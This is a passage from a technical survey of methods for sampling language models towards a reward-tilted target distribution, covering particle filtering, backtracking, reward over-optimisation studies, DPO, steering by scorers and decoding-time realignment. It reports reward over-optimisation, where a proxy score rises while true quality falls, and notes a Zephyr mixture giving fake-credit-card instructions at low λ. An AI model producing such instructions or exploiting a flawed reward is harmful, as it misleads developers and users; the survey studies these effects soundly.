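C is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any next token. In the example it is 6.4, because 2 follows A with probability 0.64 under π* and 0.1 under the reference model. D is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution over prefixes of each length and the one that the value model implies. For distributions p and q, this divergence is Σ p²/q − 1, and with expected values it is 0.10 after the first token of the example. Because D is an average, a few prefixes with badly estimated values need not ruin the result if they are rare under π*.

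The bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. With T = 100, C = 2 and D = 1, it requires four million particles for an error of 0.1, and real applications use a few dozen. Its main use is to identify what makes sampling hard. Golowich and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen3-0.6B one prompt as the reference and another as the target, which let them compute the exact values and sample from the target directly. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose as the two prompts' distributions grew more different and as the value model became less accurate, as the theory predicts. Sequential Monte Carlo also came closer to the target than best-of-n at similar running times.

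Particle filtering can fail even with a perfect value model. In the worst case, the basic algorithm needs at least on the order of √T particles, although a single particle that follows the exact token rule would produce a perfect sample. This happens because a particle's chance of survival depends on which others happen to be in the current set, and each round of resampling adds more randomness.

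Golowich and colleagues avoid this with rejection. Their variant picks a particle at random, extends it by one token and accepts the result with probability W(s,z)/(ηW(s)), where η is large enough to keep this below 1, repeating until it has accepted N particles. The next token then follows the steered token rule regardless of the other particles, so with exact values the sample is exact even for N = 1. With an imperfect value model, the error is at most the sum over all steps of the square root of the chi-squared divergence, divided by √N. Rejection requires more attempts per token, on the order of η.

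Some particle methods decide which particles to keep without checking how their continuations score. Golowich and colleagues prove that when the values can be wrong by a constant factor, any such method needs a number of particles that grows with the length T, at least about as fast as log T / log log T. The best known algorithms need a number that grows at least in proportion to T, and whether checking continuations would help is an open question.

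On mathematics problems, sampling more accurately from π* does not reliably produce more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to steer a small Qwen2.5 model and ran each method 100 times on every problem in Math500. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles, taking the highest-scoring particle as the final answer, was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But when they varied how sharply the scorer separated good prefixes from bad ones, settings with a larger chi-squared divergence often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that a sharper scorer removes more wrong solutions but also loses some kinds of correct ones. Losing those correct solutions is harmless when any correct answer will do, but it takes the sampler further from π*.

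### Backtracking and other corrections

A sampler with a single candidate can also correct its mistakes if it can delete what it has written. Rohatgi and colleagues developed such a method, called VGB, in 2025. Earlier work had found that backtracking helped in practice, but relied on hand-tuned settings for when and how often to do it. VGB instead makes deletion part of a random walk whose probabilities come from the value model.

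The idea goes back to Jerrum and Sinclair's 1989 work on sampling and approximate counting. Partial responses form a tree, with the empty response at the root and complete responses at the leaves. From a prefix s, a random walk on this tree adds token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z|s)W(s,z), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to W(s). From a complete response, it can only delete the last token. In the long run, the walk spends time at each complete response in proportion to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so if it is at a leaf after many steps, that response is a sample from π*. As in sequential Monte Carlo, errors in the intermediate values do not change this limit.

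In the example with expected values, the walk goes from the root to A only 40% of the time, which is too rare. But at A it continues 65% of the time, because the weight for going back is 1.32 and the weights for going on add up to 2.5. At B the weight for going back and the total for going on are both 2, so it continues 50% of the time. The higher rate of completion after A makes up for the lower rate of starting with it.

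With perfect values, VGB's walk is as likely to delete a token as to add one, so it needs on the order of T² steps, taken one after another, to cover a distance of T. With enough hardware, sequential Monte Carlo can extend all its particles at once and needs only about T rounds. The two methods are closely related, and Golowich and colleagues show that a run of VGB can be matched step by step with a run of a certain particle filter.

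Zhu and Lu correct whole responses instead of single tokens. A steered decoder writes a complete response, then another, and a Metropolis–Hastings test decides whether the new one replaces the old. The chance of acceptance is

min(1, [π*(y_new)/P(y_new)] / [π*(y_old)/P(y_old)]),

where P is the steered decoder's distribution. The partition function Z cancels in this ratio. In the example, steering by expected values makes the A responses too rare and the B responses too common. The test always accepts a move from B to A but accepts a move from A to B only 53% of the time, which restores the proportions of π*. Under Zhu and Lu's assumptions, the running time grows as T³, faster than for sequential Monte Carlo, but only with the logarithm of the required precision.

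### Updating the weights while sampling

All these samplers keep the reference model frozen, which limits their efficiency. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* proves a lower bound of almost T² value queries, which settles a question Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010 and means that the random walk is close to optimal.

The same work shows how a sampler could do better by learning during generation. Test-time training updates a model's weights as it generates, using the scores of its partial answers. The theory represents this by assuming that π* belongs to a known class of candidate distributions, because a network can represent only some distributions. The sampler starts by drawing tokens one at a time from the average of all the candidates. It stops when the value model's estimate for a prefix is at least 2R times the average's probability for it, where R is the largest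 factor by which the estimate can be wrong. The prefix's probability under π* must then be at least twice its probability under the average. At most half of the candidates can give the prefix that much probability, so the sampler discards the others and continues with the average of those that remain.

For a fixed vocabulary, the number of queries the refined procedure needs grows roughly as T times the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate distributions. With T = 1,000 and exp(1,000) candidates, this is about 32,000, compared with a million for T², ignoring constants. The target is still π*, because the updated distribution only proposes text and a final rejection step corrects its bias. However, the algorithm must enumerate every candidate distribution explicitly, which is impossible for a real network. Ordinary test-time training updates the weights by gradient steps,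 which the theorem does not cover.

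## What happens when the reward is wrong

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from reaching it. The distinction matters most when the reward is wrong, because better sampling then brings the model closer to a bad target, and its responses can become worse than the reference model's.

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores A2 at 2.77. People dislike A2, and its true reward is −2. The other three scores are correct. The table compares several samplers at β = 1.

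| Sampler | Chance of A2 | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-2 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-4 | 19% | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Tokenwise tilt by expected value | 25% | 1.12 | −0.09 |
| π* | 36% | 1.29 | −0.40 |
| Best-of-10 | 40% | 1.53 | −0.39 |

The exact sampler gives the bad response 36% of the time, and the less exact tokenwise sampler 25%. The tokenwise sampler does better only because its error happens to counteract the reward model's. If A2's score were correct, the same error would make the tokenwise sampler give the best response less often.

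Best-of-n first improves and then gets worse as n grows. Two draws raise the true reward because they mostly replace A1 with B1 or B2. With more draws, A2 turns up more often and is chosen whenever it does. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### Curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against these smaller models.

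With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

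Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold reward against the trained reward model's score rather than against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Larger reward models gave better results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

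Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, β controls how far a model moves towards a wrong target but does not correct it.

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the falling part of the curves. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then the true reward rises by a fixed share of any rise in the score, which is half when the variances are equal. The true reward would then grow more slowly than the score but never fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the reward model greatly overrating a rare type of response, as with A2.

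### Curves for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

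As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. A small β lets a model move further from the reference, and models trained with one often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model was the most prone to this decline, and IPO was less prone to it than the other two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

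Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which leaves the probabilities of responses outside the dataset underdetermined, as it did for A2 in the earlier example. When they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

Among models of the same size, those whose implicit reward ranked more pairs correctly did not write better summaries. A developer who watches only this ranking accuracy, or the training loss, could miss when the model starts to get worse.

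Later variants have reduced over-optimisation but not removed it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared several on summaries and dialogue. At β = 0.01, all the earlier methods over-optimised except χPO, which uses a stricter penalty than KL. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, adds importance sampling, which reweights fixed data to resemble draws from another distribution. IS-DPO stayed much closer to the reference model and did not over-optimise.

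### How much optimisation the labels can support

More preference labels make a reward model safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

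σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The dependence on K, the divergence, follows from the shape of the aligned distribution. Tilting a normal distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. K is then σ²/(2β²), so the gain in mean reward is σ√(2K). This also explains why reward tends to rise with the square root of the divergence, which the Bayesian view of RLHF leaves unexplained.

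The dependence on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the labels gains at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

Additional labels therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of divergence. If we ignore p, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take about a trillion comparisons.

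To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest true reward each trained model could achieve. They did this with both best-of-n and reweighting the 8,192 responses by exp(r/β), which closely approximates π*. The two methods gave nearly the same curve, so the limit comes from the reward model and not from a poor sampler.

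For the smallest reward model and best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The data therefore rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. For larger models with clean labels, √log M fitted slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

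### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

Best-of-n, controlled decoding and reward distillation rely on an explicit reward model, usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a score. DPO relies on its implicit reward. The two kinds of reward can be trained on the same labels with the same loss, but they generalize differently to new responses.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested how often they picked the preferred response. On data like the training data, they were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

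The gap affected later training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then trained it further on fresh responses labelled by one of the two reward models. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on what changes. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

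| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worst when the meaning stayed similar but the words changed. Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward is computed. An explicit model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An update that raises one response's score therefore usually raises the score of a paraphrase. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" takes probability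 from "sure" in the same position, so the reward of an equally good answer can fall.

In an extreme case, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to favour a few responses that agreed with a statement over a few that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time.

Another explanation had been that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model recognised 99.3% of them, slightly more than the explicit one. It could not generate any correct routes itself, so a model can evidently recognise good responses without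 being able to write them.

Reward distillation probably doesn't keep the full advantage of explicit rewards. It trains the language model to match an explicit reward model's scores on the training pairs, but the rewards for other responses still depend on the language model's token probabilities. Best-of-n scores each candidate response with the explicit model. No study here measures that difference. Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of reward gaps, which π* depends on.

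### Tempering the reference model

Pessimistic distillation guards against a faulty reward during training, by using several reward models. Developers can also correct for one when they generate responses, without retraining the language model. Wang and colleagues do this by changing how much weight the reference model gets. Their target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α exp(r(y)/β).

The distribution proportional to π_ref(y)^α exp(r(y)/β) equals π* when α = 1. A higher α favours responses that are more likely under the reference model. Soft best-of-n samples approximately from this distribution if (α − 1) log π_ref(y) is added to the scaled reward r(y)/β.

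In the four-response example, α = 2 reduces the chance of A2 from 36% to 8% and raises the average true reward from −0.40 to 0.19. If A2's score had been correct, the same change would have reduced the average reward from 1.29 to 0.58. Tempering makes all rare responses with high scores less likely, including the good ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose the weights α and β using a small set of examples with known answers. They tested this on ScienceQA, which contains multiple-choice science questions, with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could control. The reference model alone answered 63% correctly when sampled and 66% when it always gave its most likely answer. With weights fitted to 200 examples, the combination generally did at least as well as the better of the model and the reward. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, its fitted weight became negative,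 so a low score counted in an answer's favor.

The same idea extends to several models. SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, raises each model's probability to its own fitted power and multiplies the results. Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models on GSM8K's school word problems. One model generated up to 200 answers, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

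| Model that writes the answers | One answer | Best-of-n, best simple score | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The gains over best-of-n are small, and they disappear when the strongest model writes the answers. For Gemma and Qwen2, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5, so much of the improvement came from a stronger model judging a weaker model's answers. Anyone who can run Phi-3.5 would get better results by using it to write the answers. Fitting the weights to maximise accuracy also pushes the pool towards a single answer, so developers who want variety have to limit the weights.

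### Mixing several imperfect rewards

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, keep the aligned distribution as the goal but try to recover the true reward. Their method, MARTINI, takes several cheap scores R1 to Rk and learns a function g that combines them. The target is

π_g(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(R1(y), …, Rk(y))/β).

To fit g, the developers need true rewards, or rankings based on them, for a small set of responses. If they have the rewards themselves, they minimise the mean squared error between g and the true rewards.

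The error in the reward translates directly into a distance between targets. If π_true is the aligned distribution for the true reward, and g has the correct average, then for weak tilts

KL(π_true‖π_g) ≈ (mean squared error)/(2β²).

Halving β thus roughly quadruples the divergence caused by the same reward error. For the mistaken score of A2, after correcting the average, the formula gives 0.0054 at β = 10, and the exact divergence is 0.0051. At β = 1, the formula gives 0.54 and the exact divergence is 0.41, so the formula is only a rough guide for strong tilts.

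The mean squared error cannot fall below the part of the true reward's variance that the proxy scores leave unexplained. If every score misses the same flaw, no combination of them will reveal it. More examples help to fit g, but only a new kind of score can lower this minimum error.

Sargood and colleagues tested MARTINI on models that generate a whole output in a few steps instead of token by token. For text, they combined four scores and used another language model's measure of fluency as the true reward. With either 256 true scores or 256 rankings, MARTINI's targets were closer to the true target than those of the other methods. Stronger steering matched the distribution of true rewards better but eventually made the text itself less like samples from the true target.

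For images, MARTINI with 32 true scores per task reduced the average gap to the true target's reward from 7.5 without steering to 1.3. SLOP left a gap of 2.0, and equal weights left 2.7. This comparison somewhat favours MARTINI, because SLOP is designed to maximise the true reward rather than match a particular tilt. Equal weights produced a target slightly closer to the true one, though, with an estimated divergence of 0.44 against MARTINI's 0.47. The researchers chose the steering strength using true rewards that would not be available in practice.

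In a test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, mixing five scores raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 61.8% to 64.5%. But the share that were physically valid, whether or not they were accurate, fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

### Pessimistic selection

SLOP and MARTINI both need some true rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead limit the damage that an unknown error can do. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. For a sampler π, define coverage as

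C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y),

which is the average of π/π_ref over the sampler's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model can overstate the sampler's average true reward by at most ε√C. In the example, ε is 1.07 and C is 3.01 for π*, so the limit is 1.85. The actual overstatement is 1.70, which is close to the worst case.

Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Every method has cases in which it falls short of a sampler with coverage C by at least ε√C/4. Best-of-n can come close to this limit if coverage meets strict conditions and n is well chosen, but it gets worse if n is too large.

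Their alternative penalises C instead of the KL divergence. Maximising E[r] − (γ/2)C and setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) max(0, r(y) − λ)/γ,

where γ is the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's weight now grows in proportion to its reward, not exponentially. The method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws responses from the reference model and uses a form of rejection sampling to approximate this distribution.

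With γ = 1, the pessimistic sampler produces A2 in the example 16% of the time. An ordinary tilt with the same average score, at β = 1.6, produces it 19% of the time. The benefit is small here, but it grows with the size of the reward model's mistake. If the reward model gave A2 a score of 10, π* at β = 1 would produce it 99.9% of the time and the pessimistic sampler 51% of the time.

On GSM8K with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n became more accurate at first and then less accurate as n grew. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not decline, because beyond a certain number of draws it stopped raising the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues prove that extra draws can't cause over-optimisation beyond a point set by the penalty. However, the method gets a lower reward when the scores are right. If A2's score of 2.77 were correct, the pessimistic sampler's average reward would be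 0.87, compared with 1.29 for π*.

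## The three routes in use: cost, flexibility and combinations

DPO and reward distillation use extra computation once, during training, and the trained model then generates text at its usual speed. Controlled decoding and best-of-n leave the language model unchanged but add computation to every response. Which approach uses less computation overall depends mainly on how many responses the model will generate. Developers also have to consider how long users will wait and how often the reward is likely to change.

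### The work behind one response

To generate a response of T tokens, a model trained with DPO or distillation runs T times, like any other language model. Tokenwise control also needs a value model to score the candidates for each token. If the value model has a separate output for every token in the vocabulary, it scores all the candidates in one run, which adds T runs per response. If it can only score one extended prefix at a time, it needs a run for every candidate, which adds 200T runs with 200 candidates, as in FUDGE.

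Blockwise selection with K candidates generates KT tokens and scores K prefixes after each block. Best-of-n generates nT tokens and scores n finished responses.

The table shows this calculation for a 512-token response and a scorer one eighth the size of the language model. The last column gives the total number of tokens the two networks process, weighted by network size, if both cache their computations for tokens already processed.

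| Method | Tokens generated | Scorer runs | Tokens written before the user sees any | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 512 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokenwise control, all candidates scored at once | 512 | 512 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Tokenwise control, 200 candidates scored separately | 512 | 102,400 | 1 | 26 |
| Blockwise selection, K = 6, blocks of 32 tokens | 3,072 | 96 | 32 | 6.8 |
| Best-of-50 | 25,600 | 50 | 512 | 56 |

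The table uses K = 6 and n = 50 because Mudgal and colleagues found that these gave similar results when the reward was response length. The eightfold saving over best-of-50 may not hold for other rewards, since blockwise selection did not match best-of-n on helpfulness.

With enough hardware, a developer using best-of-n can generate 50 candidates in parallel in little more time than it takes to generate one, but the extra candidates occupy memory and processors that could serve other users. Best-of-n also cannot display a long essay as the model writes it.

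### Measured delays

In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the delay for a method related to controlled decoding. Their Residual Alignment Model (RAM) pairs a large frozen model with a small language model trained on preference data. The large model proposes several candidates for the next token, and the small one chooses among them using its own probabilities. The researchers compared RAM with Aligner, an earlier method in which a small model rewrites the large model's finished draft. The large model had 8 billion parameters, the small one had 1 billion, and the prompt was 126 tokens long.

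| System | Delay before the first token, seconds | Tokens per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.022 | 17.5 |
| RAM | 0.31 | 21.9 |
| Aligner | 10.14 | 25.2 |

RAM's delay of a third of a second is 14 times that of the large model alone, but a user would hardly notice it. Aligner's delay of ten seconds is about the time the large model needs to write 177 tokens. Best-of-n would cause a similar delay, since it too must wait for complete responses. The speeds in the last column are harder to interpret, because RAM is faster than the large model alone despite doing more work per token. Some other difference between the set-ups must have affected these figures.

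Steering can also increase compute by making responses longer. Liu, Liu and their co-workers compared RAM with controlled decoding, using a 1-billion-parameter scorer for each. On prompts that tested helpfulness, responses averaged 230 tokens without steering, 247 with RAM and 310 with controlled decoding. On summaries of Reddit posts, controlled decoding had a higher raw win rate than RAM, 52.9% against 52.1%. After a correction for length, RAM had the higher win rate, 65.1% against 61.9%.

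### When training pays for itself

One unit of computation here is a single forward pass of the language model over one response. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two units. For each preference pair, DPO runs the trained model and the reference model on both responses, which takes four units, and then runs two backward passes, which take about four more. UltraFeedback has about 63,000 pairs, so training on all of them once takes about 500,000 units.

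In the example above, blockwise selection uses 5.75 more units per response than a trained model does, so DPO would make up for the units used in training after about 88,000 responses. Efficient tokenwise control uses only an eighth of a unit more than a trained model, so DPO would need about four million responses to make up the difference.

These figures exclude the training of the value model, and including it would lower both thresholds. They also give reading and writing equal weight, although a model can read a finished response much faster than it can write one. This difference also favours DPO, because DPO training only requires the model to read responses. A popular service would soon pass both thresholds, but a research group that wants a few thousand responses might reach neither.

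Reward distillation takes slightly more compute than DPO, because a reward model has to score each training response once. Using fresh samples adds much more compute, because the language model has to generate them.

A small add-on network takes far less compute to train than the language model. RAM's small model is one eighth the size of the large one and needs two forward and two backward passes per pair, with no reference model. This takes 0.75 units of compute instead of 8, or nearly 11 times less. Training also takes less memory because the developer doesn't store gradients for the large model, but generation requires enough memory for both networks.

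### Access and later changes

The methods also differ in how much access they need to the language model and in what a developer can change later. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which appears in the last column, is explained below.

| Method | Access needed | Extra network when generating | To change the reward | To change the strength of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Weights | None | Collect new labels and retrain | Retrain or use DeRa |
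| Reward distillation | Weights | None | Compute new scores and retrain | Retrain or use DeRa |
| Tokenwise control | Next-token probabilities | Value model | Train or add a value model | Change β |
| Blockwise selection | Samples that continue a given text | Value model | Train or add a value model | Change K or the block length |
| Best-of-n | Complete responses | Reward model | Replace the reward model | Change n |

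Best-of-n works even with a commercial model that returns only text. Tokenwise methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, and the two networks usually have to share a vocabulary. The vocabulary requirement is a practical obstacle for RAM, because vocabularies can differ even within a model family, as with Llama 2 and Llama 3. A blockwise scorer avoids this problem by tokenizing the candidate text with its own vocabulary.

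Mudgal and colleagues tested how easily a developer can combine two rewards after training. They used one value model to score helpfulness and harmlessness and another to score length. When they selected blocks by helpfulness and harmlessness alone, responses became longer than the original model's. They then subtracted a multiple of the length score during generation, which brought the length back to normal but lowered the win rate. By changing the multiple, a developer can choose a different compromise between length and win rate for each request without retraining.

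Adding the scores is valid because the value models predict expected values, and the expected value of a combined reward is exactly the sum of the separate expected values. Soft values do not have this property. In the four-response example, suppose we split each reward into two equal halves and learn a soft value for each half, with β = 1. For the prefix A, each soft value is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.26, so the two add up to 0.52, but the correct soft value for the full reward is 0.92. For B, the sum is 0.69, which is correct. Adding the soft values therefore wrongly ranks B above A, as ranking by expected values also does. A developer who wants to sample from π* for a new combination of rewards generally has to learn a new soft value.

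Value models can also be reused with language models they weren't trained for. In principle, they should not transfer exactly, because a prefix's expected value depends on which model completes it. Mudgal and colleagues took value models trained for PaLM 2-XXS and used them, unchanged, to select blocks from two larger models, PaLM 2-S (for length) and PaLM 2-XS (for helpfulness and harmlessness). In both cases, blockwise selection did about as well as best-of-n, the strongest alternative. This would be useful to a developer who updates the language model often, since DPO would need a new training run each time. But all the models came from one family, so their completions may have been unusually similar.

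### Changing β without retraining

Choosing β usually means training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that one aligned model is enough in principle. Write π_β for the aligned distribution with penalty β. Its formula gives

π_β(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Raising both sides to the power λ multiplies the reward's exponent by λ. Multiplying by π_ref(y) then gives the aligned distribution for a penalty of β/λ, up to a constant:

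π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) π_β(y)^λ.

This is a geometric mixture of the two models, equal to the reference model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tilt, and values above 1 strengthen it. The reward does not appear in the mixture, so the method works for models trained with DPO as well as with reinforcement learning. If the aligned model has learned a faulty reward, DeRa changes the strength of its influence but does not correct it.

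The mixture is defined over whole responses, so computing its probabilities exactly requires another intractable sum. DeRa instead mixes the two models one token at a time. At each step, it adds λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits and samples the next token from the result.

The aligned model's preference for a token reflects the soft value of the extended prefix. DeRa multiplies the old soft value by λ, but the soft value also changes with β. In the four-response example, A's soft value rises from 0.92 at β = 1 to 1.64 at β = 0.5, because a stronger tilt makes A2 a more likely continuation, while B's stays at 0.69. Because DeRa keeps the old value for A, it starts with A too rarely when it strengthens the tilt. The table shows the effect when the aligned model is exactly π* for β = 1.

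| λ | Intended β | Starts with A, exact | Starts with A, DeRa | Chance of A2, exact | Chance of A2, DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 48% | 53% | 15% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 56% | 56% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87% | 61% | 84% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Weakening the tilt causes only a small error here, but strengthening it causes a large one.

The experiments show a similar pattern, although they compare DeRa with retrained models and not with the exact distribution. On Reddit summaries, the researchers aligned a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model for each value. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and DeRa's win rates generally matched those of the retrained models, even at λ = 10. With both methods, a β below 0.1 gave better summaries. The researchers also used a more sensitive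 measure, how often a model gives the preferred of two summaries a higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ grew.

DeRa runs two models, so generation takes twice the time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this but gives worse results. Another option is to use DeRa only to find a good β and then train one model at that value. Liu and colleagues tried this with Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, DeRa's score stayed near its peak at λ = 0.5, so they retrained the model at the corresponding β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, close to the original's 7.37, and kept more of the reference model's mathematical ability.

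Users could also adjust λ for each request, but setting it too low or too high can cause problems. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the Zephyr mixture gave instructions at λ = 0, warned against it at λ = 1 and produced incoherent text at λ = 10. In another test, a PaLM 2 model was asked to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding anything. It invented content when λ was very low, did the task properly at λ = 2 and copied the list word for word at λ = 5.

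The same algebra can combine several rewards. If a developer has a model π_i aligned to each reward r_i, the target for the weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1−Σλ_i) × Π π_i(y)^λ_i,

where λ_i is the weight of reward r_i. Mudgal and colleagues write that methods such as DPO would need retraining for every new combination of rewards. With DeRa they do not, though the developer has to train one full model per reward and run them all during generation, and the token-by-token version is still approximate.

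### Adding selection to a trained model

A developer can also train a model and then use controlled decoding on it. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a DPO model, using a value model trained without any of the DPO model's responses. With eight candidates per block (K = 8), the combination had a KL divergence of about 5 from the reference model, half from DPO and half from selection. Its win rate was about the same as that of selection from the reference model with K = 32. At higher divergences, the combination was slightly better than selection alone.

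Combining DPO with selection saves candidates because selection needs disproportionately more of them as the divergence grows. The bound on the divergence for each block is log K − (K−1)/K, which is 1.20 for K = 8 and 2.50 for K = 32. Doubling the divergence through selection thus takes four times as many candidates, and doubling it again would take about 400 candidates. DPO supplies part of the divergence without any extra candidates. The two contributions do not add exactly, however, because the total depends on how much DPO has raised the probability of the responses that selection keeps, and this may be more than it has raised the probability of the average response.

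In the earlier comparison, with length as the reward, blockwise selection from the original model beat best-of-n from the DPO model at the same generation budget. When Mudgal and colleagues applied both methods to the DPO model with four candidates, the methods performed equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who already has a DPO model and can generate four candidates can therefore choose whichever method is more convenient. Best-of-n needs no value model, while blockwise selection lets the user start reading sooner.

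RAM also improved models already trained with DPO. With GPT-4 as judge and a correction for length, adding the 1-billion-parameter network to an 8-billion-parameter DPO model raised its win rate from 68.0% to 72.2% on helpfulness and from 73.1% to 79.9% on harmlessness. The tests used only 300 prompts, so the smaller gain could be partly due to chance. The same small network also worked with a version of the large model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that a developer could train the network once and reuse it.

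### Training a model to imitate the steered one

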